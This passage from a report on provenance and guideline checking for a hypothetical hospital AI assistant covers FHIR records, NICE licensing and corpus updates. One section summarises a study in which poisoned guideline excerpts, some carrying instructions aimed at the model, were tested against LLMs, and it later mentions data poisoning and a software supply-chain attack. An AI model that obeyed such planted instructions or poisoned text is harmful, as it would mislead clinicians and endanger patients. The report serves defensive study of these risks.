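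A hospital might keep the old limit because nobody noticed the new edition, or because its kidney specialists measure the drug in these patients' blood and adjust the dose. The protocol's wording could be identical in both cases, so the record needs to include the hospital's reason for departing from the national advice. If no reason is recorded, it is safest to assume that the protocol is out of date.

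The record also needs the author, the committee that approved the protocol, the exact recommendation and edition it adapts, and an expiry date. FHIR has fields for most of these. HL7 defines an endorser as a person or organisation that officially endorses an artifact "for use in some setting", which fits a hospital committee. The end date of the effective period can serve as the expiry date, and the relationship type "derived-from" can link the protocol to EG41.

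Deciding where to record the reason for a departure is harder. The maker could use HL7's *RecommendationJustification Profile*, also a draft, which is for the rationale, evidence and judgments behind a recommendation. A plain-text note would do until the profile is final.

The hospital should record roles as well as names. Moreau and Missier give the example of a student who publishes a web page for an academic department. It may matter a great deal that the department asked for the page, even if it doesn't matter which student published it. By the time someone finds an error in P-17, the junior doctor who drafted it may have moved to another hospital, but the thrombosis committee will probably still exist.

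An expiry date is useful only if the hospital has decided what happens when it passes. If the assistant removed P-17 automatically, doctors would lose the on-call team's telephone number along with the outdated dosing advice. The hospital could ask the maker to hide expired doses and keep showing contact details with a warning.

The link to the national guideline also prevents false reassurance. Suppose P-17 copies a paragraph from EG41 and the search returns both documents. The assistant might then present them as two independent sources that agree. Its software could use the link to detect that both came from the same recommendation.

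### What went into one answer

The answer log has to connect these documents to what a doctor saw on a particular night. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* provides a format for much of that information. It is an implementation guide, a set of instructions for using FHIR to record how AI produced or changed health data.

The guide requires every FHIR resource that AI has influenced to carry the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). The label does not identify the AI or show whether a clinician checked its work, but an optional Provenance resource can. Its agents can include the AI system, with its version and manufacturer, and the person who reviewed the output. Its entities can include the prompts, the model card and other material that the system received. HL7 gives clinical practice guidelines as an example of such "reference input".

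One of the inputs in the guide's full example is a PlanDefinition, a resource that can represent a clinical protocol. The maker could link the record of recommendation 2.3 in a similar way. If the maker saved only the prompt, it would still have the guideline's text, but anyone looking for answers based on edition 3 would have to search the wording of every prompt.

HL7 has not yet formally published the guide. The current build is numbered "1.0.0 - STU 1" (STU means "standard for trial use"), but HL7 marks it as not an authorised publication and warns that it changes regularly. According to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), the guide was in ballot reconciliation in August, the stage at which its authors deal with comments from a vote, and another ballot was possible. At that time developers could use the label, the Provenance resource or both, but HL7 has since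 made the label mandatory. A hospital that asks for the guide in a contract should therefore specify a dated build.

Malte Sussdorff of the German company cognovis described a system that already uses a draft and runs in two practices with about ten doctors. It transcribes speech, hides patients' identities, uses an LLM to suggest FHIR resources, and saves them with Provenance after a doctor approves them. He estimated about an hour with an AI agent to connect the guide to the product, then a day of implementation. This is one developer's account of a small system, but it suggests that a small company could manage the work.

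Sussdorff's system passes the output of one AI to another, a case the guide did not cover in August. He saves the transcript as a separate resource, with its own Provenance, before the LLM uses it. The maker of the invented assistant could do something similar by recording the search and the writing separately. If an answer left out the kidney limit, the maker could tell from the two entries whether the embedding model failed to find the passage or the hosted model received it but did not use it.

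The guide covers only health data in FHIR form. A doctor may read the assistant's answer and never save it to a patient's record, so the maker needs its own log that records the same information. Prompts in that log may include patients' details, which HL7 advises developers to protect. HL7 also relies on the software that produces the data to declare its use of AI. If a doctor retypes an answer into the patient's notes, the notes system won't detect that it came from AI and so won't label it.

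### One recommendation, forwards and backwards

The invented assistant's records for recommendation 2.3 might look like this:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Agent | Link back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 2.3, edition 4 | Publication, 16 November | The institute | Recommendation 2.3, edition 3 |
| PDF, hash 31af...77c0 | Download, 1 December, 09:02 | The maker's update program | Edition 4 |
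| Plain text, hash c58e...0b12 | Extraction, 09:14 | PDF tool 6.2 | The PDF |
| Passage 8812 | Splitting, 09:20 | The maker's splitting program | Page 23 of the plain text; recommendation 2.3 |
| Corpus release 2026-12-01 | Embedding and indexing, 13:30 | example-embed 2.1.0; the maker's indexing program | Passage 8812 and all other passages |
| Answer 5127 | Search and writing, 2 December, 03:10 | example-embed 2.1.0; example-llm-2026-08-14 | Passage 8812; system prompt version 14 |

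A doctor asks the assistant whether a patient with DVT and a creatinine clearance of 25 can take Examplaban. The assistant replies that EG41 recommends against the drug when the clearance is below 30. The doctor remembers a limit of 15 and opens the citation, which shows recommendation 2.3, edition 4, with its date. If the doctor still has doubts, a pharmacist can follow the links from answer 5127 to passage 8812, then to page 23 and the PDF that the maker downloaded.

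The hospital can also start from the recommendation and look for patients who may have been harmed. The institute published edition 4 on 16 November, but the assistant used edition 3 until 1 December. A search of the answer log for the old recommendation 2.3 during those 15 days returns the 14 affected answers. In two, the doctor had entered a clearance of at least 15 but below 30. The log contains no patients' names, so the hospital contacts the two doctors, who check whether either patient received the drug.

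The same search finds P-17, because its record links to the old recommendation. The thrombosis committee can then adopt the new limit or record why it is keeping the old one.

### What the licences allow

An accurate provenance record can also show that the maker copied text without permission. NICE has a free, perpetual licence for reusing its content in the UK, including in commercial products, but it excludes AI. A company that wants to use AI on content from NICE's data feed has to apply through the form for that feed. For any other AI use, it has to write to NICE and explain how it will use the content and the outputs, and where the outputs will be available.

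On an earlier page, NICE required written permission, a signed agreement and, for international use, a fee. An archived NICE price list set the charge for overseas syndication at £40,000 a year, including updates. The price may have changed, so a small company should ask for the current one before promising the assistant to a hospital abroad.

The free licence doesn't govern the invented assistant, but an AI agreement could include some of the same conditions, such as the ban on changing the wording or structure of an individual recommendation. An assistant that paraphrased recommendations would break that rule, and one that displayed only half of a bulleted list might too. The maker should ask NICE about paraphrasing before designing the answers. Ive and colleagues' line-selection method would be easier to defend because it keeps the guideline's own words. It also removes the risk that the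 model changes "consider" to "give".

Another condition requires an attribution and a disclaimer even when the product is based on NICE's content but doesn't show it. The attribution includes the year, the title and, where possible, a link to the source. If the maker has recorded these details for each recommendation, its software can add the right notice to every answer.

A single website may also contain material from several owners. Like the British National Formulary, Clinical Knowledge Summaries need a separate licence, for which NICE refers applicants to the company Agilio Software. The free licence also excludes the "full" versions of guidelines that NICE commissioned from National Collaborating Centres. The maker should therefore record each document's owner instead of assuming that the same terms apply to everything on NICE's website.

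Hospital protocols can bring in licensed text without anyone noticing. If a protocol at the invented hospital quotes a NICE recommendation, the free licence may well have allowed the hospital to copy it, but that licence doesn't cover use in AI. The maker's agreement for the data feed might not cover the quotation either, because the text came from a hospital document and NICE handles AI use of content from outside the feed separately. The hospital and the maker could ask NICE to cover such quotations, or the maker could replace each one with a link to the same recommendation in the feed.

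The maker also needs a plan for the end of a licence. Under NICE's free licence, a user who breaks the conditions loses the rights automatically, and NICE does not guarantee to keep supplying the information. If an AI agreement ended and required deletion, the maker would have to use the links in the provenance record to find the text in source files, extracted text, passages, summaries, embeddings and saved prompts. But deleting the saved prompts would destroy the evidence of what doctors had read, which the hospital might need if a patient came to harm. Before signing, the maker should ask for the right to keep a closed archive for safety investigations.

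## Checking that guideline text is intact, current and authoritative

The provenance record for recommendation 2.3 shows where the text came from and what happened to it before it reached the doctor. Someone still has to use that record to decide whether the doctor should rely on the text.

Guideline text is intact if it has the same clinical meaning as the text the issuer published. It is current if the issuer has not replaced or withdrawn it. It is authoritative if the issuer has standing to advise on the patient, in the place where the doctor works.

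Text can have any two of these properties and lack the third. After 16 November, a perfect copy of edition 3 of the invented guideline EG41 is intact and comes from the right institute, but it gives the old kidney limit. Treatment advice that a drug company published yesterday could reach the assistant unaltered, although the hospital never agreed to follow that company. The maker could download edition 4 within an hour of publication and still show doctors "51 mg" because the extraction tool misread a footnote.

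| Property | Fields that help | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Hashes of the text at each step | Compare the stored passage with the issuer's own copy | A mistake in the issuer's copy |
| Current | Version, last review, effective period, what it replaces | Ask the issuer's feed or website for the latest edition | New evidence that the issuer has not yet considered |
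| Authoritative | Issuing body, country, population, hospital approval | Compare the issuer with the hospital's approved list for that topic | A disagreement between two approved issuers |

Software can do most of the checking that guideline text is intact and current, but the hospital has to decide whose advice it follows. The assistant should also show the result of each check separately. A doctor might reasonably take a single green tick marked "verified" to mean that the advice was up to date, even if the software had only matched a hash.

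### Can a model spot an altered guideline?

The maker could leave much of this checking to the LLM if it could recognise bad guideline text. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested that ability at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*. They wrote 500 cases of emergency and hospital patients, each with a clinical question. For each case, they paired an authentic guideline excerpt with a copy with one change, which ranged from removing a safety warning to adding an instruction aimed at the model.

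Each of 21 models saw the two excerpts in random order and had to choose the more trustworthy one. The models picked the authentic text in 59.4% of the 10,500 choices, where guessing would have given about 50%. In the study's supplement, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues break the results down by type of change:

| Change in the altered copy | Authentic text chosen |
|---|---|
| Label showing an archived version | 93% |
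| Made-up citation | 66% |
| Instruction aimed at the model | 62% |
| Reversed recommendation | 60% |
| False endorsement | 57% |
| Wrong patient group | 54% |
| Missing allergy information | 54% |
| Missing or reversed contraindication | 54% |
| Wrong dose | 52% |
| Missing safety warning | 42% |

The main paper gives different rates for each type, but its counts add up to 12,002 choices, so the supplement's figures seem safer.

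The models did best when a label revealed the answer, but an old file in a real corpus often has no such label. The PDF of edition 3 was current when the institute published it, and its contents did not change on 16 November. The 93% result is therefore a good reason to give the model a text's status, but it doesn't show that a model will recognise an old edition without such a label.

The order of the excerpts affected the models' choices more than the content did. The models chose the first excerpt about 73% of the time. They chose it in 82.3% of cases when it was authentic and 63.3% when it was altered, a difference of only 19 percentage points. As a result, their accuracy fell from 82.3% when the authentic excerpt came first to 36.7% when the altered one did. GPT-4o-Mini chose the first excerpt 96% of the time.

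The order of the two texts probably also explains the unusually low score for missing warnings. Eleven of the 21 models scored exactly 40% on those 40 cases, which would happen if the altered copy came first in 24 of them and each model always chose the first text. The models seem more likely to have overlooked the missing words than to have preferred guidelines without warnings. In about two-thirds of all wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two texts as equivalent.

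The test was also artificial, because a model could not answer "neither", refer the question to a pharmacist or look anything up. The invented assistant never has its model choose between two copies of one guideline. Many of the models tested were small or are now old. Four had fewer than ten billion parameters, and one dated from December 2023. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, scored 78.2%.

Larger models may depend less on order. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tried to steer Claude 4.1 Opus, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro towards one answer position in medical multiple-choice questions, and the models' accuracy stayed broadly stable. But choosing between different answers is easier than noticing that one of two nearly identical texts is missing a sentence, so this is only weak evidence that the same models would do well at spotting altered guidelines.

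### Old advice and what retrieval repairs

Outdated text is a more ordinary problem than tampering. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test built from 3,411 series of guidelines, each from one organisation on one topic. The researchers drew from these 721 pairs of old and new versions that gave different advice, and wrote a multiple-choice question about each pair. The options included the new advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

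Without any documents to consult, GPT-5 chose the new advice 70.7% of the time and the old advice 15.1%. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines rather than dropping at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data because fewer people have cited them so far. A maker therefore can't assume that a model knows every guideline published before its training cutoff.

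Search tools did not always improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on questions about current advice without tools, 85.3% with one set of tools and 76.6% with another. On questions about what an older guideline had recommended, the better set raised its score from 37.7% to 51.9%. Guan and colleagues examined one failure in which the model found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that may have contradicted it.

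The invented assistant searches a curated corpus instead of the whole web, which should avoid some of this. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader collection that included PubMed, Wikipedia and textbooks. Medical experts judged only 22% of the retrieved passages relevant. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the search improved results on the harder tests.

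In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would reject outdated advice if someone put it forward. Their test, DriftMedQA, covers seven models and 4,290 scenarios based on HIV and diabetes guidelines. GPT-4o endorsed current advice 90% of the time but rejected outdated advice only 39.5% of the time.

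The researchers wrote the "outdated" advice by hand, so it may never have appeared in a real guideline. The test may measure how readily a model agrees with plausible bad advice more than how well it recognises outdated advice. This also matters to hospitals, since a doctor may include last year's dose in a question and ask the assistant to confirm it.

Retrieval made every model tested better at endorsing current advice, but made two small ones, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, worse at rejecting outdated advice. Combining retrieval with further training to prefer current advice gave the most consistent results. Wu and colleagues could not train the proprietary models this way because they had no access to the weights, and the maker of the invented assistant has the same problem with its hosted model.

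Newer models do better when they have the right text, but they still leave things out. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 1,709 changes from 308 guideline revisions. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for the updated advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of 14 models, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice for 91.6%, but fully carried over only 77.9%. With EG41, a reply that called edition 4 stricter about kidney disease but omitted the new limit would presumably count as recognising the change without fully carrying it over.

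Two clinicians reviewed 300 replies from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and judged 144 incomplete. They found 61 of those clinically wrong, so an incomplete answer is not always dangerous. GPT-5, which did the main scoring, marked more replies in the same sample as complete than the clinicians did, so the true rates of full incorporation could be somewhat lower than the published ones.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first. The share of replies with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete replies barely changed. For the invented assistant, it would be simpler to keep the old recommendation out of the prompt. The study doesn't show how much that would help, because every model that received the new text also received the old recommendation.

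### Retracted and contradictory evidence

A recommendation can also lose its support before the issuer reacts, for example if a journal retracts the trial behind it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 well-known retracted articles. In more than 80% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. They wrongly reported at most 55 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted.

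Products with internet access also did poorly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the articles. Three tools designed for researchers did not do this for any article. The sample is small and the tools have changed since, but a program could have looked up each article in a retraction database without relying on a model's guess.

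There is less evidence on contradictory sources. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, gave five small or older models research abstracts that contradicted one another. The models' answers then shared fewer words with the official medicine leaflets used as the standard. The paper reports an average fall of 18.2%, although its results table gives about 12%. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether an answer is safe, because an instruction to give a drug and an instruction not to give it can share almost all their words.

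### Why the checks belong outside the model

A hash comparison would have detected every altered copy in the Mount Sinai test, including those with missing warnings, if someone had recorded the hash of the authentic text. A lookup on the issuer's website would have shown which of two editions was newer. Both checks take little effort and give the same answer every time, regardless of the order of the documents. The experiments therefore support checking text before it reaches the model.

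These tests don't show how often live products go wrong. Omar and colleagues put an altered text in every pair, whereas a real corpus of 10,195 passages might contain one altered passage or none. Their 40.6% error rate therefore doesn't measure how many of a hospital's answers are wrong. The other tests also used prepared questions, and most of the models were not the best available in December 2026.

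Outside checks can miss mistakes in what people enter in the record. If someone labels a children's protocol "adult", every hash and date can still be right. A strong model might flag to a pharmacist that the doses look too low for adults. That would be a useful extra check, as long as the maker doesn't treat the absence of an alert as approval.

### When two issuers disagree

Checking authority is harder when two respected bodies give different advice. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes such a dispute over ME/CFS, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome. NICE's guideline NG206 rules out graded exercise therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as primary treatments, while IQWiG, a German institute, reports that CBT has a short-term benefit. Both bodies appraised the PACE trial but reached different judgments.

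NG206 also reversed NICE's earlier guideline, CG53, which is now outdated, so a product for English hospitals can remove it from the searchable corpus. NG206 has not made IQWiG's report outdated, because one issuer can't supersede another's work. Authority depends on where the doctor works as well as on who wrote the text. A doctor in Leeds would normally follow NICE, while a doctor in Cologne might give more weight to IQWiG.

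Chen's system, ARCagent, handles the dispute with a conflict registry, which lists topics on which guidelines disagree and each issuer's position. When a question contains certain phrases, the software checks whether the retrieved passages come from issuers with opposing positions. If they do, it instructs the model to present both positions and name the source of each. The registry is a plain text file that a clinical specialist can edit without retraining the model or rebuilding the index.

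The evidence that this improves answers is mixed. An LLM scored ARCagent at 92.5% on questions about conflicts and a version without the full method at 86.2%. But when three medical graduate students rated answers to all the questions without knowing which system wrote them, ARCagent got 93.6% and its underlying model, Grok-4.20, got 94.1% on its own. The test also covers only one disease.

If a question doesn't match any of the listed phrases, ARCagent ranks the disputed passages lower in the search results, so a doctor who asked "What can I offer for fatigue?" might never learn that the issuers disagree. It would be safer to trigger the warning from the retrieved recommendations, whatever words the doctor used.

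An entry for the invented hospital might look like this. The decision and dates are made up, but the positions are the ones Chen reports.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Topic | CBT for ME/CFS |
| NICE, NG206 | Not as a primary treatment |
| IQWiG, N21-01 | Short-term benefit |
| Reason for the difference | Different appraisals of the PACE trial |
| Issuer the hospital follows | NICE |
| Who decided, and when | Clinical guidelines committee, 12 October 2026 |
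| Next review | 12 October 2027, or when either body publishes a change |

The assistant would answer from NICE and add a line such as "IQWiG (Germany) reports a short-term benefit from CBT", with a link. It should not blend the two sources, because if one body recommended five days of an antibiotic and another ten, an answer of seven days would be advice that neither had issued.

If doctors saw every disagreement, they would soon learn to ignore the notices. The hospital could limit the notices to differences that would change a patient's treatment and keep the rest in the registry. A committee should make that choice, because a product maker that settled such disputes on its own would in effect be writing clinical policy.

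### Updating the corpus

In the earlier example, edition 4 of EG41 took 15 days to reach the assistant, and 14 answers relied on the old recommendation in the meantime. A planned procedure could have shortened this to three days:

| Invented date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | The institute publishes edition 4 | The assistant still uses edition 3 |
| 17 November, 06:00 | The maker's program checks the institute's website | It finds edition 4 and adds a notice to answers that cite EG41 |
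| 17 November, 11:00 | Software compares the two editions | Recommendation 2.3 has changed: the limit is now 30 instead of 15 |
| 17 November, 12:00 | A pharmacist reviews the change | The assistant stops showing the old recommendation |
| 18 November | The pharmacist signs off the new text | The hospital learns that its protocol P-17 needs a review |
| 19 November | The maker rebuilds the index, tests it and releases it | The assistant uses edition 4 |

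The program should record every successful check, even when nothing has changed. Otherwise a broken connection looks the same as a month in which the institute made no changes. If the check fails two days in a row, a person should visit the website. Some issuers offer no feed and announce changes only by email or on a news page, so the maker needs a named person to watch each one.

A new document on the same topic doesn't necessarily replace the old one. When Zeng and colleagues reconstructed the history of their guidelines, they separated direct revisions from summaries, companion papers, commentaries and parallel publications. They looked for positive evidence that the new document updated or replaced the earlier one, and did not accept a later date and a similar title as enough. Without this rule, the maker's program could delete EG41 when the institute published a two-page summary of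 it.

The best starting point for the comparison is ordinary software that marks every changed character, because it can't overlook a number. It will also mark every corrected comma, so an LLM could then sort the results into changes of dose, patient group, strength of recommendation and so on. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract changes in this way, and a second GPT-5 check kept 1,709 of the 1,849 candidates. They told the model to favour precision over completeness, and these figures don't measure how many real changes it missed.

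By signing off, the pharmacist confirms that the stored text matches the published text, that the list of changes is right, and that any linked definitions or tables are up to date. The pharmacist doesn't have to repeat the institute's review of the evidence. They should see the old and new wording side by side, with the original page open.

What the assistant should do before sign-off depends on whether the new edition restricts or widens use of the drug. Under edition 4, fewer patients can receive examplaban, so continuing to show the old limit could cause harm, and the pharmacist is right to hide it at once. If edition 4 had made the drug available to more patients, a notice would probably have been enough for two days.

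When the maker adds edition 4, it also has to remove edition 3 from the index and check that it is gone. The two versions of recommendation 2.3 differ by a single number, so their embeddings will be almost identical and a search could easily rank the old one first. Suppose edition 3 accounts for 34 of the corpus's 10,195 passages and edition 4 produces 35. The new total should be 10,196, and a total of 10,230 would mean that the old passages were still there.

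The maker should also search for the old wording, "creatinine clearance below 15". The results should include P-17, with a warning that it is under review, but nothing from edition 3. Old text can also remain in saved answers, summaries and backups. If a server fails in December and an engineer restores a copy of the index from early November, edition 3 returns with it. The recovery plan therefore needs a step that reapplies every removal made after that copy.

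The old edition still belongs in a closed archive, where investigators can check what the assistant showed on a given night. Chen would keep superseded versions in the knowledge base alongside current ones, so that no guideline's position is suppressed. That is a good reason to keep current guidelines that disagree, but a weaker reason to keep advice that its issuer has replaced. A ward assistant has little need for old editions, and the weak scores for historical questions on TempoMed-Bench suggest that any search of old editions should be separate and limited by date.

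### Withdrawing advice in an emergency

Three days is too long if the institute announces that a printed dose is ten times too high. For such cases, the invented assistant needs a block list that its software checks before sending any passage to the model. Adding a recommendation to the list blocks it immediately, without a new index or release.

The block also has to cover everything derived from the recommendation. If the maker blocked only recommendation 2.3, the search might return P-17, with the same wrong dose under the hospital's name. The software can use the links in the provenance record to find P-17 and any stored summaries and block their doses too, while leaving the on-call telephone number visible.

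Once the passage is removed, the model might answer from what it learned in training, which could include the same error. The software should bypass the model and show a fixed message, such as "The institute has withdrawn this dose. Call the on-call pharmacist", with a link to the institute's notice. Doctors who were shown the dose in recent days also need to be told, and they can be identified from the answer log.

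At the invented company and the hospital, any on-call pharmacist can block a recommendation alone. Restoring one takes two people, because a mistaken restoration could put a dangerous dose back on the screen. If a block is mistaken, doctors only have to make a phone call. A retracted trial is usually less urgent. If a monthly search of a retraction database shows that a study cited in EG41 has been retracted, the maker should tell the institute and the hospital's committee instead of blocking the recommendation automatically, because the advice may rest on several other trials.

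## How complete and how reliable existing AI bills of materials are

The searches, alerts and block lists described so far only work if the records behind them are accurate. A hospital that receives a bill of materials for the invented assistant can ask four questions about it, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

| Question | Possible failure in the invented assistant's bill | How the hospital could find it |
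|---|---|---|
| Are the fields filled? | The embedding model has no licence entry | Run a program that checks the file for blanks |
| Are the entries meaningful? | The output filter's description reads "filters output" | Ask a pharmacist to read it |
| Are the entries true? | The bill lists edition 4 of EG41, but the index still holds edition 3 | Search the index for the old wording |
| Do they describe what is running now? | The maker updated the gateway library the day after it issued the bill | Ask for a list taken from the live servers |

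Researchers have the most data on the first question, probably because software can answer it in seconds.

### What 97,940 generated bills contained

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from about 2.9 million on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. They produced a bill for each with *AIBOM Generator*, a free program from OWASP, a software-security foundation. The program reads a model's public page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100. The average score was 54.31.

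The generator sorts the fields into five categories and calculates the score like this:

$$\text{score} = P \times \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \, \frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of fields in a category, $f_i$ is the number of those fields that contain something, and $w_i$ is the most points the category can earn. The penalty factor $P$ removes 5% of a bill's points if it lacks five or more "important" fields, and 10% or 20% if it lacks several "critical" fields.

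The averages that Erfan and colleagues report give these points:

| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

With the 5% penalty, 57.00 becomes 54.15. The reported average is slightly higher, probably because some bills escaped the penalty.

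More than a third of the points come from the required fields, which give the file's format, the format's version, a serial number and the bill's version. The generator can fill in all four without any information about the model. An otherwise average bill with nothing in the model card category, which covers the training data, limitations and safety risks, would still score about 48.6 after the same penalty.

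Almost all of the 97,940 bills had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had more than placeholder text there. About 73% gave a licence, 39% named a dataset, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment.

No bill had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations, which suggests that the generator didn't extract these fields, whatever the publisher had written. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear. But what publishers put on a model's page also matters. Technical limitations appeared in 49% of bills for models whose pages linked to a research paper and named a dataset, compared with 7% for models whose pages did neither.

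Some of the 269 bills that shared the top score, 68.7, were for versions of the medical models BioMistral and MedGemma. A hospital choosing between models by score would have ranked these versions highly, but their bills also lacked an entry for intended use.

These figures come from one generator and from public pages about single models. They don't cover whole products or show how complete a bill is when a company writes it for a paying customer. The maker of the invented assistant could run the generator on its embedding model if that model's developer had published it on Hugging Face, but not on its prompts, guidelines or hosted model.

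### When a filled field is wrong

Ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) have a longer history, but they are often incomplete too. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that Nocera and colleagues examined 186 open-source projects and found that only 7% of the SBOM files had every field on the US government's 2021 list. This figure is hard to compare with the 100% for AI bills because the 2021 list includes suppliers and dependencies, which a program can't fill in without information about the product.

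Different tools also list different dependencies for the same software. According to the survey, Yu and colleagues ran four popular generators on 7,876 projects and got inconsistent lists, partly because the tools name packages and define dependencies differently. At least some of those lists must have been wrong, even if every field was filled in. For Python projects, one tool listed an average of about 14% of the libraries more than once.

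A tool that reads only a project's list of declared packages can miss components the program loads later. One system in the survey therefore runs the software in an isolated environment and compares the components it observes with those declared. Another recalculates hashes from the source files and checks them against the bill. The maker of the invented assistant could use both methods on its own software because it has the files and controls the servers.

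### What a signature proves

To sign a bill, the issuer's software computes a hash of the file and uses a secret key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from that secret key and that nobody has changed the file since. The hospital also has to know that the public key belongs to the product maker and that nobody has stolen the secret key.

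A signed bill can still contain false entries. If an employee at the invented company types "edition 4" while the index still holds edition 3, the company will sign the mistake. The bill it signed in August will still pass the signature check in December, after three product updates. Signed software builds have the same weakness. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the project's real pipeline signed the malware.

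Signing still helps with accountability. If the hospital later finds that an entry was false, the maker can't easily claim that someone else wrote it or that the file changed in transit.

### Tying the entries to facts

A signature is better evidence if the signer observed the events it describes. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform, built at Ghent University and the research centre imec, that trains a model and writes the bill itself. A developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, but can't run their own code. The platform hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the bill and a log of the steps it took. If the developer later substitutes different weights, their hash won't match the original.

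Producing the bill took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Vandendriessche and colleagues assessed security by reasoning through types of attack and did not report how many attacks the platform caught. They acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would get through, in which case the bill would still record the dataset's hash correctly. The prototype handles only certain table and image tasks in one programming framework, so it can't yet train an LLM.

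The AIBoMGen platform also has its own supply chain. It checks its software with Trivy, the scanner that attackers used to steal LiteLLM's publishing token in March 2026. A buyer who trusts the platform is also trusting the tools that run on it, though using Trivy doesn't mean the attack reached AIBoMGen.

Most models pass through several organisations, and no single platform records every step. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of signed statements. A supplier would sign the hash of its dataset, the model's developer would sign the weights and link them to the dataset and training code, and the product maker would link its software to the weights. If someone found a flaw in a training library, a user could follow the links to every model that depended on it.

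Safronov and colleagues support the design with four use cases but no measurements. One use case is detecting poisoned data, but the method compares hashes, so it would detect changes made to a dataset after signing but miss poisoning that happened before. They also leave open how to withdraw a statement that turns out to be wrong. In the invented corpus, a signed release containing "51 mg" would still have a valid signature after the pharmacist reported the error.

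A buyer who has the model's files can test some entries directly. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, adopted this approach at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory after two disappointing trials of AI bills of materials. In the first trial, many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to continue at scale. In the second, on the laboratory's own LLM platform, many questions required information that publishers had not released.

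Nathanson and colleagues' replacement, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), checks a model's files and saves the results as evidence. On a compressed copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it blocked a file in an unsafe format and rejected another in which the researchers had altered a single byte. Its probe for signs of contaminated training data worked much less well, scoring 0.646 in a trial with a sample of 30, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers would use such a result to decide what to investigate, not to approve a model.

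None of these methods records what a product does from day to day. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led design that comes closer. It is meant for trusted research environments, which are secure systems for analysing sensitive data such as health records. Small programs list the software before an analysis, monitor what loads while the analysis runs, and hash the results afterwards.

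The design was tested in a simulated environment with a model that predicts cancer outcomes from decision trees, so the results may not carry over to an LLM. Rebuilding the software from the bill of materials reproduced 98.7% of it, and the differences came from system libraries that had changed in the meantime. When the programs matched components to known vulnerabilities, 96.2% of the matches were right, and they found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities they should have found. These two figures come from a comparison with two existing scanners, which can also make mistakes.

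Radanliev and colleagues also include a program that checks the format of a bill. It requires only that each hash be text, so an ordinary word would pass. Only the separate step that computes the hash from the file can show that the entry is correct.

| Proposal | What a buyer still has to trust | Use for the invented assistant's hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The training platform and its signing key | None, unless the vendor trained the model on such a platform |
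| TAIBOM | Everyone who signs a statement, and the system that manages their keys | Limited: the vendor could sign statements, but the maker has no weights to compare with them |
| AIRS | The scanner and the source of the correct hashes | None, because it needs the model's files |
| Oxford-led schema | The recording programs and the vulnerability databases | Limited: it could cover the maker's own software, but the model's hash would be unknown |

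The maker would still depend on the vendor's statements about the hosted model and on its own comparisons of the model's replies. These proposals also largely omit the guidelines. AIRS explicitly excludes document stores used for retrieval, and the other three deal mainly with training data and software. The maker's log of each extraction and indexing step is therefore better evidence for the corpus.

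Each entry could state where the information came from and how confident the author is in it, an idea from the Johns Hopkins trials that would add little work for the maker. For example, "Fine-tuned on medical abstracts" would carry the note "developer's web page, not checked", so that a reader would not mistake it for something the maker had verified.

### Do bills become paperwork?

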